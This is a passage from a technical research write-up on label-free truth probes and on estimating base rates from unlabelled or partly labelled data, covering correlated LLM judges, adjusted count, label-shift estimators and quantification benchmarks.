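The skewed conditions were extreme. About 1,830 safe sequences were available for training, so a pool that was 99% safe could include at most about 18 malicious ones. No proportions between 50% and 99% were tested, so the results don't show where performance starts to fall. The test set had only about 690 sequences. Sampling error alone makes an AUROC near 0.75 uncertain by about 0.04 either way, so small gaps between methods are weak evidence of a real difference.

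No pool contained only malicious sequences, so this experiment has no equivalent of the all-wrong maths pool, which was the favourable end of the maths experiment. That end matters less than the other for anyone building a detector, since most of the code they can collect will be harmless.

The command results are weak evidence against one possible explanation of the maths result, that a pool keeps more of the truth signal when the negative answer is always right, as "False" is for wrong solutions. The prompt for the commands asked whether a sequence was suspicious, so "No" was right for every safe sequence, yet the all-safe pool still gave poor results. The evidence is weak because the datasets differ in so many other ways. Rewording the maths question to ask whether a solution contains an error would test the explanation directly, because it would swap the answer words and leave the solutions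 unchanged.

### What the scores leave out

All these results measure ranking, not classification at a cut-off. When a probe is trained only on wrong solutions, its centred scores average zero over those solutions. If the scores are roughly symmetric, the probe would classify about half of those wrong solutions as correct at the usual cut-off, however high its AUROC.

Canavan and colleagues varied the training base rate but not the deployment base rate, which affects accuracy much more than AUROC. *They Can See It but Not Say It* (2026) gives an example from vision-language models, on a two-way visual task where 70% of the test items belonged to one class. One model gave the more common answer 99.3% of the time and had an accuracy of 69.8%, although its AUROC of 0.501 was no better than chance. A training method called SKR-ID raised its AUROC to 0.570 but lowered its accuracy to 55.5%. In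 another model, which had mostly given the less common answer, the same method raised AUROC by a similar amount, from 0.483 to 0.544, and also raised accuracy from 32.0% to 46.5%. The change in accuracy depended on which answer the model had favoured before.

Labels also entered the probe results through the choice of sign, because fitting a probe without labels doesn't determine which end of its direction means "true". Canavan and colleagues chose the end with the higher AUROC, which can only be computed with correct labels. In effect, they reported the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, which is never below 0.5. If a user picked the wrong end, a probe reported at 0.8 would score 0.2. A commenter on the forum post by Wen and colleagues scored other probes with the same formula.

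*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports on a probe trained with labels on trials where the answer the model was told to give was always the true one. On trials where the model was told to give a false answer, the probe's AUROC for truth was 0.006, an almost perfectly reversed ranking. Choosing the probe's sign after seeing this result would have changed the score to 0.994 and hidden the reversal. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000, so the truth was recoverable.

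Random probes received the same help with their signs, so they are a fair baseline for CCS and PCA. The easy-task probe received no such help because its own labels fix its sign, so its real lead on the command sequences is somewhat larger than the difference in scores. Someone could choose a probe's sign by how many statements it classifies as true, but they would need to know whether more or less than half of the statements in the pool are true.

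### Other tests of ICM in 2026

Two other groups ran ICM in 2026, but neither varied the base rate. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) used it to label examples of what different groups of people value. The larger Llama 3.1 model predicted the opinions of American political groups with 81.9% accuracy when prompted with ICM's labels and 81.0% when prompted with correct labels. But a model with 7 billion parameters did worse with ICM's examples than with none on three of four datasets.

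In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) came closer to a test on skewed data. They combined 38 statements about human rights with 213 groups of people to get 8,094 claims, such as "women have the right to equal pay". ICM's labels had an error rate of 4.1%, compared with 11.97% for the same models prompted without examples.

This apparent success is hard to confirm because the pool is very one-sided. Only seven of the 38 statements describe a violation of a right, such as people being held in slavery. If those count as false, labelling everything "True" would give an error rate of 18%. Alizadeh and colleagues also used a second version of the claims, about what people should have, in which every statement affirms a right, so labelling everything "True" would give no errors. Without consistency rules, ICM tends towards giving every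 statement the same label, and on this second version that failure would look like a perfect result.

### Failures that nobody would notice

Canavan and colleagues could see that training on correct solutions had harmed their probes because they had labels for the test set. Without such labels, a method could fail unnoticed, as they warn, and success on standard benchmarks would be misleading if the real data had the problems they studied. They recommend testing new methods on labelled datasets that reproduce those problems, but caution that real tasks may have other difficulties that their datasets lack.

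Going by the maths results, a user with a pool of only wrong solutions would get a probe that ranks new solutions well, while a user with a pool of only correct solutions would not. Both probes would call some solutions right and others wrong, so neither user could tell without labels how well their probe ranks new solutions.

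## What unlabelled data can and cannot reveal about the base rate

One judge's verdicts on one unlabelled pool do not determine the base rate, the share of statements in the pool that are true. Knowing the base rate would be enough to move a cut-off, correct a prompt's bias towards one answer or rebalance a set of examples, even without knowing how well a probe ranks statements. Every method that recovers it adds an assumption, and these assumptions fail in different ways.

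### One judge, many possible base rates

A judge here means anything that labels statements true or false, such as a probe or a prompted model. Suppose a judge with hit rate h and false-alarm rate f calls 60% of a pool true. In general,

share called true = π × h + (1 − π) × f

Each row of this table gives exactly 60%:

| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 20% |
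| 0.90 | 0.10 | 62.5% |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 80% |
| 0.65 | 0.05 | about 92% |

There is one equation and three unknowns, and a larger pool would only make the 60% figure more precise. With h and f measured on labelled data, one could solve for the base rate π, but label-free elicitation has no such measurements.

Full truth scores leave the same ambiguity. If we divide a pool into true and false statements in any way, then relabel a random tenth of the true ones as false, the implied base rate falls but the scores stay the same. The new "false" group mixes the old one with some true statements, and we can't rule out this division without knowing something about how false statements score. *Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2020) gives the algebra.

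Lu, Niu and colleagues (2018) proved a related result in *On the Minimal Supervision for Training Any Binary Classifier*. Even when the base rates are known, no fixed reweighting of the losses for the two possible labels makes the average over one unlabelled pool equal the true average loss for every classifier. Their theorem assumes that the classes do not overlap, and that the loss is bounded and lower for confident right answers than for confident wrong ones.

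### Which side is true?

Unlabelled data can be explained equally well with "true" and "false" swapped throughout. If 62.5% of statements are true, and a judge labels 90% of true statements and 10% of false ones as true, it labels 60% of all statements as true. The result is the same if 37.5% are true and the judge labels 10% of true statements and 90% of false ones as true. For a model that answers in words, the second explanation is implausible because the model would be wrong nine times in ten. A probe trained without labels has no default sign to show which of its outputs means "true", and an unknown base rate doesn't help to choose one.

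In an appendix, Burns and colleagues propose a way to tell which side of a probe means "true" without using labels. If the probe puts two statements on opposite sides, one should be true and the other false, so joining them with "and" should give a false statement and joining them with "or" should give a true one. The side where the probe puts the "and" statement is then the false side. The test requires that the model can evaluate compound statements and that the probe still works on them.

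The test also requires one of the two statements to be true and the other false. Suppose the base rate is 99% and the probe has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. Only about 8% of the statements on the probe's false side are false, so most pairs from opposite sides contain two true statements. If the probe is as accurate on compounds as on single statements, 83% of the "and" statements land on the true side, and the test wrongly labels that side "false".

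A safer version of the test would compare "or" statements with "and" statements. An "or" statement is true whenever the matching "and" statement is, so the true side should receive more of the "or" statements. In the example, it receives 90% of them and 83% of the "and" statements. The gap equals (h − f) times the share of pairs that differ in truth. If the pool is all true or all false, no pair differs, so the gap is zero and the test can't identify the true side. The original test would still pick a side, because a centred probe splits even such a pool in two.

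### Assuming a shape for the scores

One way to recover the base rate is to assume that the scores of true statements follow one bell curve and those of false statements another. A program can then search for the two curves, and the share of statements in each, that best reproduce the pool's scores. The share in the true statements' curve estimates the base rate. If the curves differ and both classes are present, only one combination of curves and shares produces a given mixture, but the mixture doesn't reveal which curve belongs to the true statements. Prototypical calibration fits a model of this kind.

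A base rate estimated from unlabelled scores depends on the shape assumed for the scores of true and false statements. Suppose every statement in a pool is true, but 70% are familiar facts that score around +3 and 30% are obscure ones that score around −1. A program that assumes one bell curve for true statements and another for false ones would fit these scores well, but it would count the obscure facts as false and report a base rate of 70% instead of 100%.

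du Plessis and Sugiyama (2013), in *Clustering Unclustered Data*, give a medical example of classes that don't match clusters: a diseased thyroid can be overactive or underactive, so the patients form two groups. They also built an artificial dataset in which each class consisted of two separate clumps, and two standard clustering methods failed to find the classes.

The estimated base rate depends more on the assumed shape of the score distributions when the pool is skewed. If 1% of statements are false, their scores have to be separated from the tail of a distribution 99 times as large. A slightly heavier tail among the true statements would look much the same as a small group of false ones.

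### Three judges with independent errors

With several judges, an assumption about their errors can replace the one about shape. The new assumption is that, among statements with the same truth value, one judge's verdict carries no information about another's. Dawid and Skene (1979) based a method on this assumption. It starts with guessed labels, usually from a majority vote, and uses them to estimate each judge's error rates. It then re-estimates the labels, giving more weight to judges with lower estimated error rates, and repeats both steps. Parisi, Strino and colleagues point out in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) that each round improves the fit, but the process can settle on a solution that is not the best one.

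They start instead from how often the judges agree. Code each verdict as 1 for "true" and 0 for "false", and let d be a judge's hit rate minus its false-alarm rate. If errors are independent, two judges' verdicts are correlated only because both respond to the truth, and their covariance is

cov(i, j) = π(1 − π) × dᵢ × dⱼ

The theorem requires statements drawn independently from one population, judges that are pairwise independent given the truth, and a pool that contains both true and false statements. The factor π(1 − π) is the same for every pair, so the covariances rank the judges by d once an assumption such as "most judges beat chance" fixes the sign. But they don't reveal the base rate, because two judges with d = 0.5 on a balanced pool have the same covariance, 0.0625, as two judges with d ≈ 0.83 on a pool that is 90% true.

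Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, added triples. Take each judge's verdict minus its own average, multiply the three results, and average over the pool:

cov(i, j, k) = π(1 − π)(1 − 2π) × dᵢ × dⱼ × dₖ

In a mostly true pool this is negative, because the rare false statements pull all three judges down together. Dividing it by the square root of the product of the three pairwise covariances cancels the judges' accuracies and leaves a number that depends only on the base rate:

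R = (1 − 2π) / √(π(1 − π)), so π = ½ × (1 − R / √(R² + 4))

Answers from three judges can determine the base rate and the judges' hit and false-alarm rates, which answers from one judge cannot. For example, three judges like the one in the third row of the first table, with a hit rate of 0.7, a false-alarm rate of 0.2 and a base rate of 80%, each call 60% of statements true. Their pairwise covariances are 0.04 and their triple covariance is −0.012, so R is −0.012/0.008, or −1.5, and the formula gives the correct base rate of 80%. Then d is √(0.04/0.16), or 0.5. Combined with the 60%, this gives the hit rate, 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7, and the false-alarm rate, 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2.

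The exact conditions are stricter than those for ranking. Jaffe and colleagues require:

- at least three judges, with every three of them independent given the truth;
- statements drawn independently from one population;
- a positive d for more than half the judges, which settles the sign;
- at least three judges whose average accuracies on the two classes differ from one another and from one half (the algebra above needs only the second part).

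The error then shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of statements, the same rate as when counting from correct labels. A second method from the same paper tries each possible base rate and keeps the one that makes all the verdicts most probable. It requires that the judges be jointly independent and that their error rates and the base rate stay within known limits away from 0 and 1. It was more accurate than the first method in simulations with base rates of 50%, 65% and 80%. *Ensemble Learning with Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Models for New Physics Searches* (2026) applies the approach to classifiers of particle collisions.

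The assumption that most judges beat chance is reasonable for models that answer in words, but it is meaningless for a set of probes trained without labels, because each probe's sign is arbitrary.

Very skewed pools also weaken the signal, because the covariances between judges are proportional to π(1 − π), the same factor that centring imposes on probes. At a base rate of 99%, the three judges in the example would have pairwise covariances of about 0.0025. With 1,000 statements, the sampling error of each covariance would be about 0.0067. Reducing that error to a quarter of the covariance would take more than 100,000 statements.

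### Judges that share their mistakes

The method fails completely when the judges are copies of one model. If three judges always give the same verdict, the formulas imply that all three are perfect and that the base rate is the share of statements they call true. Partial copying causes smaller errors. In the next table, the true base rate is always 80% and each judge's rates are 0.7 and 0.2, but all three judges give one shared verdict on some randomly chosen statements.

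| Statements with a shared verdict | Estimated base rate | Estimated hit rate | Estimated false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 73% | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 40% | 65% | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| All | 60% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The estimate moves towards the share of "true" verdicts, and the judges appear increasingly accurate. In the 40% row, the errors of any two judges have a correlation of about 0.4.

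Real language models are about that similar. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 items from each of three datasets. On the main dataset, which asks whether one text implies or contradicts another, their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By a standard formula, nine such judges provide as much information as about 2.2 independent ones (9/(1 + 8 × 0.39)). All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Dawid and Skene's method closed at most 11% of the gap in accuracy between this panel and one with independent errors.

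The answers counted as correct were the majority votes of 100 annotators, and a third of the items were those that divided annotators most, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. But the judges were also equivalent to two independent judges on a task that asked which of two replies was better.

Choosing less closely related models should help somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agreed more on wrong answers when they shared a developer or architecture or were similar in size. Accurate models also agreed more on wrong answers, so better judges may be less independent. Asking one model repeatedly is even worse. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings from one model were only as informative as one or two independent ratings, and a standard statistical model that assumed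 independence underestimated error rates, as in the table.

Can the verdicts themselves expose shared errors? Three judges can produce eight patterns of verdicts, whose shares give seven independent numbers. The unknowns are six error rates and the base rate, also seven, so nothing is left over for a check. Four judges leave some slack. If their errors are independent, then

cov(1, 2) × cov(3, 4) = cov(1, 3) × cov(2, 4)

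and a pair of close relatives among them would upset the equality. Parisi and colleagues prove a general version for what they call a cartel, a group of judges that all aim at some target other than the truth. One common factor no longer explains the covariances, and two are needed. Related models don't have to conspire to behave like this. A shared misconception is enough.

The check fails when every judge shares the same errors. In the table above, all pairs have equal covariances, so a fourth judge of the same kind would satisfy the equality. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) models the dependence between judges, but it has to assume a form for that dependence. If all the judges learned the same popular belief from the same text, that belief takes the place of the truth in the equations, and the estimated base rate is the share of statements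 that the judges jointly accept.

### Limits that hold whatever the errors

Another approach is to find all the combinations of base rate and accuracy that are consistent with the verdicts, rather than a single estimate. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) does this without assuming independence. For each possible split of the answer key between true and false, it calculates how many verdicts each judge could have got right. If no split allows every judge to meet a required standard, at least one judge must fall short of it.

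With two classes the reasoning is short. Suppose the standard is to be right on more than half of the true statements and more than half of the false ones. A judge that calls a share q of the pool true can meet it only if

2q − 1 < π < 2q

Unlabelled data can show that two judges of the same statements can't both be right on more than half of the true statements and more than half of the false ones. If one judge calls 90% of the statements true, it can meet that standard only if the base rate is above 80%. If the other calls 30% true, it can meet the standard only if the base rate is below 60%. The base rate can't be both, so at least one of them fails.

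In Corrada-Emmanuel's example, GPT-4 and a panel of researchers graded 25 comparisons of chatbot replies as a win for either side or a tie. For every possible answer key, at least one of the two graders fell short of the "better than half" standard on some grade. The alarm doesn't identify which grader. It also doesn't go off when judges make the same mistakes, and Corrada-Emmanuel says the small example doesn't establish that the alarm is useful for safety.

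The same inequality gives a range for the base rate if we assume a minimum accuracy for the judge. If the judge that calls 60% of statements true is right more than half the time on both true and false statements, the base rate is above 20%. If it is right at least 90% of the time on both, the base rate is between 56% and 67%. These ranges hold however the errors are distributed, but the minimum accuracy has to come from outside the unlabelled pool.

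### Comparing pools

A second pool can do some of the work of extra judges. du Plessis and Sugiyama consider two pools that differ only by label shift, with base rates π and π′. Subtracting how common a kind of statement x is in one pool from how common it is in the other gives

p(x) − p′(x) = (π − π′) × [p(x | true) − p(x | false)]

If the first pool has the higher base rate, whatever is more common there than in the second pool is more typical of true statements than of false ones. Neither class has to form a single cluster. With 40 items in each pool and base rates of 20% and 80%, the method mislabelled 14% of items on one benchmark and 18% on another, while k-means clustering mislabelled 27% and 43% respectively. These figures take the better of the two possible signs. But the formula gives only a product, so it doesn't reveal π or π′.

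Lu and colleagues proved that two such pools are enough to train any type of classifier if we know the base rate in each pool and in the pool where the classifier will be used. The two training pools must have different base rates. The average loss in each is then a mixture, in known proportions, of the average loss on true statements and the average loss on false ones, which gives two equations in two unknowns. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find the base rates.

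Roberts, Mani and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised Learning under Latent Label Shift*, do find them, by adding a condition about pure regions. Suppose the base rates are 80% and 40%. A kind of statement that is always true is 0.8/0.4 = 2 times as common in the first pool as in the second, and a kind that is always false is 0.2/0.6 = ⅓ times as common. Every other kind falls in between. The largest and smallest ratios, 2 and ⅓, are visible without labels, and they give

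π′ = (1 − ⅓) / (2 − ⅓) = 0.4 and π = 2 × 0.4 = 0.8

In practice, Roberts and colleagues train a classifier to guess which pool an item came from, group items with similar guesses, and factorise the resulting table of counts. Their theorem requires that:

- the pools differ only by label shift;
- there are at least as many pools as classes, and the number of classes is known;
- no class's shares across the pools can be derived from those of the other classes (with two classes, at least two pools must have different base rates);
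- each pool contributes equally to the combined data, which resampling can arrange;
- each class has a region of inputs where no other class occurs, containing at least some fixed share of the combined data;
- the joint distribution of inputs and pools is known exactly, as it would be with unlimited data.

It then identifies every pool's base rate and the probability that any given input belongs to each class, but not which class is which. *Making Binary Classification from Multiple Unlabeled Datasets Almost Free of Supervision* (Wu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) resolves this using only the knowledge of which of two pools has more positive examples. People may know this even when they can't judge individual statements. For instance, a stronger model's solutions are probably right more often than a weaker model's solutions to the same problems.

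The approach can also fail in that example, because the two models' solutions will differ in style and length as well as in correctness. A method that looks for whatever feature differs in frequency between the pools may detect style instead, and its estimate of the base rate would then be the share of tidy solutions.

### Regions that contain only one class

Pure regions can be hard to find, because a popular misconception may get as high a truth score as any fact. Suppose the highest truth scores are only nine times as common among true statements as among false ones, and the lowest scores are only nine times as common among false statements as among true ones. In the example above, the extreme ratios then change from 2 and ⅓ to 1.76 and 0.45, and the formula returns 74% and 42% instead of 80% and 40%. For a pool that is 99% true, it would return 89%.

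Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2013), in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, replace pure regions with a weaker condition called mutual irreducibility. It holds if neither class's distribution is a mixture containing some of the other's. They prove that this condition uniquely determines the base rates of two pools, provided the pool named as the truer one has the higher base rate. Two bell curves with different means and equal spreads satisfy the condition without any pure region, because the ratio of their densities grows without limit in one tail and shrinks to zero in the other.

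The same idea works with one mixed pool and a sample known to contain a single class, a problem called mixture proportion estimation. The sample requires labels for one class, though not for the other. For any range of scores,

known class's share of the pool ≤ (share of the pool in the range) / (share of the known sample in the range)

because members of the known class alone would put that many items in the range. The smallest such ratio over all ranges equals the known class's share exactly if the other class is irreducible with respect to it, meaning that the other class's distribution contains none of the known class's.

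Unequal spreads can violate this condition. *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013) notes that, for normal distributions with different means, the condition holds if the known class is at least as widely spread as the other. Suppose that known true statements score +1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and false ones score −1 on average with a standard deviation of 2. The distribution of false scores can then be written as a mixture in which about 26% of the weight is on the distribution of true scores. As a result, a pool that is half true is estimated to be 63% true, even with unlimited data.

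The inequality is useful even when the exact base rate can't be determined. Developers of a detector for malicious code usually have plenty of known harmless code. If 40% of it falls in some range of scores, but only 38% of a new pool does, then at most 95% of the new pool is harmless and at least 5% is malicious. Malicious code may also score in that range, which would only make its true share higher. Searching many ranges for the smallest ratio between the two percentages can make the minimum malicious share look too high, because some ratios will be low by chance. The estimate also depends on the harmless code in the new pool resembling the harmless code already collected.

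## Estimating the base rate with a labelled reference set

A reference set of labelled true and false statements lets us measure the judge's hit rate h and false-alarm rate f, which an unlabelled pool doesn't determine. We can then use the share of statements in a new pool that the judge classifies as true to get a single estimate of the pool's base rate π instead of a range, provided that the pool and the reference set differ only by label shift.

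The share of statements a judge calls true is a poor estimate of the base rate by itself. Suppose a judge has a hit rate h of 0.85 and a false-alarm rate f of 0.10, and 5% of 10,000 statements are true. The judge calls 425 of the 500 true statements true, but also 950 of the 9,500 false ones, so the pool appears to be 13.75% true. In a pool that is 95% true, the same judge's estimate is too low, at 81.25%. The estimate is right only when the base rate equals f/(f + 1 − h), here 40%, because the two kinds of mistake then cancel.

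### Correcting the count

The earlier formula for the share called true, here written q, can be rearranged as

q = f + π(h − f)

Solving for the base rate gives

π = (q − f) / (h − f)

In the example, the estimated base rate is (0.1375 − 0.10)/(0.85 − 0.10), or 5%. If nothing in the pool is true, q equals f, and if everything is true, q equals h. The formula gives the distance from f to q as a fraction of the distance from f to h.

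Researchers in different fields arrived at this formula separately. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Forman's work on quantification in the 2000s made it known in machine learning as adjusted count. In 2018, Lipton, Wang and Smola developed a version for any number of classes in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. They learned only after submitting the paper that epidemiologists had used a similar estimator in 1966.

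### How small errors grow

The correction depends heavily on the false-alarm rate when true statements are rare. If the judge's real false-alarm rate on the new pool is 0.12, it calls 15.65% of the statements true. The formula, still using 0.10, returns about 7.5%, half as much again as the correct 5%. In general, if the real rates exceed the measured ones by Δf and Δh, the estimate is too high by

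[(1 − π)Δf + πΔh] / (h − f)

At a base rate of 5%, an error in f shifts the estimated base rate 19 times as much as an equal error in the hit rate, h, and at a base rate of 95% this ratio is reversed.

Random error follows a similar pattern. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance of the estimate for a pool of n statements and a reference set with m₁ true and m₀ false statements:

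variance = [q(1 − q)/n + (1 − π)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + π² h(1 − h)/m₁] / (h − f)²

The first term comes from the pool and shrinks as the pool grows. The other two come from the reference set, so more unlabelled data doesn't reduce them. The table applies both formulas to a pool of 10,000 statements, 5% of them true, and a reference set of 100 true and 100 false statements.

| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | h − f | Standard error of the estimate | Estimate if the real false-alarm rate is 0.02 higher |
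|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 3.8 points | 7.5% |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 7.7 points | 8.8% |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 22 points | 14.5% |
| 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 94 points | 43% |

Even with the good judge in the first row, 200 labels are too few to distinguish a base rate of 5% from one of 10%. In the last row the estimate is useless. The reference set's estimate of h − f has a standard error of about 0.07, so in roughly one reference set in four the false-alarm rate would appear higher than the hit rate, and the correction would go in the wrong direction.

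Choosing the reference statements well makes the estimate somewhat more precise. Lee and colleagues propose labelling a small pilot sample, then dividing the remaining labels between true and false statements based on the judge's error rates and the share of statements it calls true. For the judge in the first row, their rule would assign about 167 of the 200 labels to false statements, reducing the standard error from 3.8 points to 3.0.

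The formula can also return impossible values. If 1% of a pool is true, the judge with rates of 0.85 and 0.10 should call 10.75% of it true, but in a random pool of 500 statements the share falls below 10% almost 30% of the time, which makes the estimate negative. Likewise, the estimate exceeds 100% when q exceeds h. Lee and colleagues cut their intervals off at 0 and 1, which is sensible for reporting, but the raw value is worth keeping. If q lies outside the range from f to h by much more than chance would explain, the rates measured on the reference set no longer apply to this pool. A q inside the range doesn't show that the rates still apply, because many combinations of changed rates could also produce it.

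### More than two classes

Some pools need more than two labels, such as true, false and unclear. Black Box Shift Estimation, the method of Lipton and colleagues, replaces h and f with a confusion matrix C, whose entry in row i and column j is the share of class-j items that the classifier assigns to class i. If the vector **q** lists the share of the pool that the classifier assigns to each class, and **π** lists the true shares, then

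**q** = C**π**, so **π** = C⁻¹**q**

With two classes this reduces to adjusted count. The method requires that:

- the pool and the reference set differ only by label shift;
- every class that occurs in the pool also occurs in the reference set;
- C is invertible, which for two classes means that h and f differ.

The classifier can be biased or inaccurate, and its probabilities can be meaningless, because the method uses only its verdicts. Lipton and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, the estimate converges on the true shares as both datasets grow. Their error bound contains a factor of 1/σ², where σ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of joint frequencies of verdicts and classes in the labelled data. This eigenvalue plays the same role as h − f. Even for a perfect classifier, σ only equals the share of the rarest class in that data, so the guarantee is weak when very few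 of the reference statements are false.

Inverting a larger matrix leaves more room for noise. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that sorted 1,000 papers into six grades, from "Strong Reject" to "Strong Accept", and favoured the middle grades. They used 200 labelled papers to correct the counts. For "Weak Accept", the true number was 250, the raw count averaged 312 and the corrected count averaged 265. For "Weak Reject", the true number was 300, and the corrected average of 280 was only slightly closer than the raw average of 322. The correction also raised the standard errors of these averages from about 3 papers to about 12.

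Kimura (2025), in *Graph–Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry*, calls the plain inversion brittle because each column of the matrix is often estimated from a few hundred examples at most. Kimura's alternative treats both the matrix and the class shares as uncertain, and pulls the estimates for similar classes, such as cars and buses, towards each other. It returns a range of plausible shares instead of a single value. Sharing information between similar classes should help most when there are many classes, so it is less useful for a true-or-false task.

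### The expectation-maximization method

Adjusted count discards information by reducing every score to a verdict. A statement that scores 0.51 counts as much as one that scores 0.99. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker published a method in 2002 that uses the probabilities themselves. Let p be the classifier's probability that a statement is true, and let π₀ be the base rate of the data it learned from:

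1. Start with π₀ as the guess for the new base rate π.
2. Rescale each statement's original probability by the ratio of the new prior to the old one: p′ = p(π/π₀) / [p(π/π₀) + (1 − p)(1 − π)/(1 − π₀)].
3. Average p′ over the pool to get a new guess for π.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

For example, suppose a classifier trained on balanced data gives every statement a probability of either 0.9 or 0.1 and is right 90% of the time on both classes. In a pool that is 20% true, 26% of the statements get 0.9. The average probability, 30.8%, is the first new guess. The following guesses are 24.3%, 21.9%, 20.8% and 20.4%, and they settle at 20%.

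Like self-labelling, this loop feeds a model's output back into its next round, but it does not drift in the same way. It averages probabilities instead of counting labels, so a doubtful statement adds only a fraction to the total. Every round also starts from the original p. The loop moves its estimate towards the base rate that makes the pool's scores most probable. That likelihood has a single peak, so the estimate cannot get stuck on a lower one.

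The method uses the probabilities at face value, so they must be calibrated. For example, 90% of the reference statements assigned a probability of 0.9 must be true. The next table keeps the classifier and its verdicts the same but changes the confidence of its outputs.

| Probabilities reported | Estimate for a pool that is 20% true | Estimate for a pool that is 1% true |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.10 (calibrated) | 20% | 1% |
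| 0.99 and 0.01 (overconfident) | 25.5% | 10% |
| 0.80 and 0.20 (underconfident) | 10% | 0% |

Overconfidence pushes the result towards the plain count, because the method then treats nearly every verdict as certain. Adjusted count would give the right answer in all six cases, because the verdicts and their error rates are the same in each row.

Garg and colleagues (2020) listed calibration as one of the conditions for the expectation-maximization method to find the correct base rate. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2020) recommended first recalibrating the classifier on labelled data, with a correction for any systematic bias towards particular classes. The method therefore still needs a labelled set.

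### Correcting single predictions

Step 2 of the method also uses the estimated base rate to correct individual scores. Suppose a classifier calibrated on balanced data gives a statement a probability of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. At a base rate of 5%, the prior odds are 1 to 19, so the corrected odds are 4 to 19, a probability of about 0.17.

Errors in the base rate carry over to the probability assigned to a statement. The same statement gets 0.25 with the mistaken estimate of 7.5%, and 0.39 with the uncorrected count of 13.75%. All three probabilities are below one half, so the verdict is "false" in each case, but anyone who acts on the probability itself would be misled to different degrees.

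For a classifier calibrated on balanced data, this correction is equivalent to moving the cut-off from 0.5 to 1 − π. In a pool that is 5% true, only statements that originally scored above 0.95 are more likely true than false.

Lipton and colleagues instead use the estimate to retrain the classifier, weighting each labelled example by its class's new share divided by its old one. If the training set is balanced and the new base rate is 5%, each true example gets a weight of 0.1 and each false one a weight of 1.9. Retraining can change the ranking as well as the cut-off, but it requires the labelled training data.

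### Which estimators are most accurate

*Geometry-Aware Bayesian Quantification via Compositional Data Analysis* (Moreo, González and del Coz, 2026) compares six estimators on 42 datasets of text, images and tables, each with 2 to 100 classes. The text datasets include those from LeQua, a public quantification competition held in 2022 and 2024. For most datasets, the researchers drew 500 test pools with random class shares, then ranked the estimators by average error.

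| Estimator | Average rank, all datasets | Average rank, text |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the uncorrected probabilities | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Plain count | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| Adjusted count | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Expectation-maximization | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| Kernel density, ordinary distances | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Kernel density, log-ratio distances | 1.9 | 1.9 |

The kernel-density methods fit a smooth curve to the scores of each labelled class, then find the mixture of those curves that best reproduces the pool's scores. The labels let them measure the shape of each class instead of assuming a bell curve, as one must without labels. The log-ratio version, new in this comparison, treats the difference between probabilities of 0.98 and 0.99 as larger than the difference between 0.50 and 0.51. It beat expectation-maximization by a statistically significant margin, but not the older kernel method.

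Averaging the probabilities ranked last, below even the plain count. It is equivalent to stopping the expectation-maximization loop after one round. In the earlier example, that gave an estimate of 30.8% for a pool that was 20% true, while the plain count gave 26%. Adjusted count was only modestly better than the plain count, probably because its variance offset much of the gain from removing the bias.

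Moreo and colleagues also checked how often each method's 95% intervals contained the true class share. Intervals around the plain count missed the 95% target by 39 percentage points on average, because resampling captures the count's variability but not its bias. A Bayesian version of adjusted count missed the target by 4.4 points, compared with 10.9 for expectation-maximization and 7.9 for the log-ratio method. Adjusted count therefore had the most reliable intervals, partly because they were wider, even though it was the least accurate of the corrections.

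These rankings come from favourable conditions. The researchers sampled the test pools so that label shift held, and they chose classifiers with well-calibrated probabilities or recalibrated them first. Most methods handled pools with evenly mixed classes easily, but the estimators differed more when one class dominated. Very confident scores also caused problems. On two LeQua datasets and three others, the log-ratio method made much larger errors than the older kernel method until the researchers moved extreme probabilities towards the middle.

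### Base rates that drift

An estimated base rate may become wrong within months. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on chest X-rays when 0.1% of patients had pneumonia. In winter, it flags 5% of patients. Because the classifier was trained on data with few cases, they suspect that the true rate is above 5%.

Under label shift, the proportion of a classifier's outputs in each class changes if and only if the base rate does, as long as the confusion matrix is invertible. Lipton and colleagues use this to detect changes in the base rate by comparing recent outputs with earlier ones in a standard statistical test. On images of handwritten digits, the test was nearly as sensitive as one that used the correct labels, and better classifiers made it more sensitive.

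The simplest way to track a drifting rate is to apply adjusted count to each day or week separately, with the same reference set throughout. Windows with few statements give noisy estimates. With rates of 0.85 and 0.10 and a base rate of 5%, a window of 200 statements adds a standard error of 3.2 percentage points, while a window of 5,000 adds 0.65 points but may blur a sudden change. Averaging over recent windows has the same trade-off.

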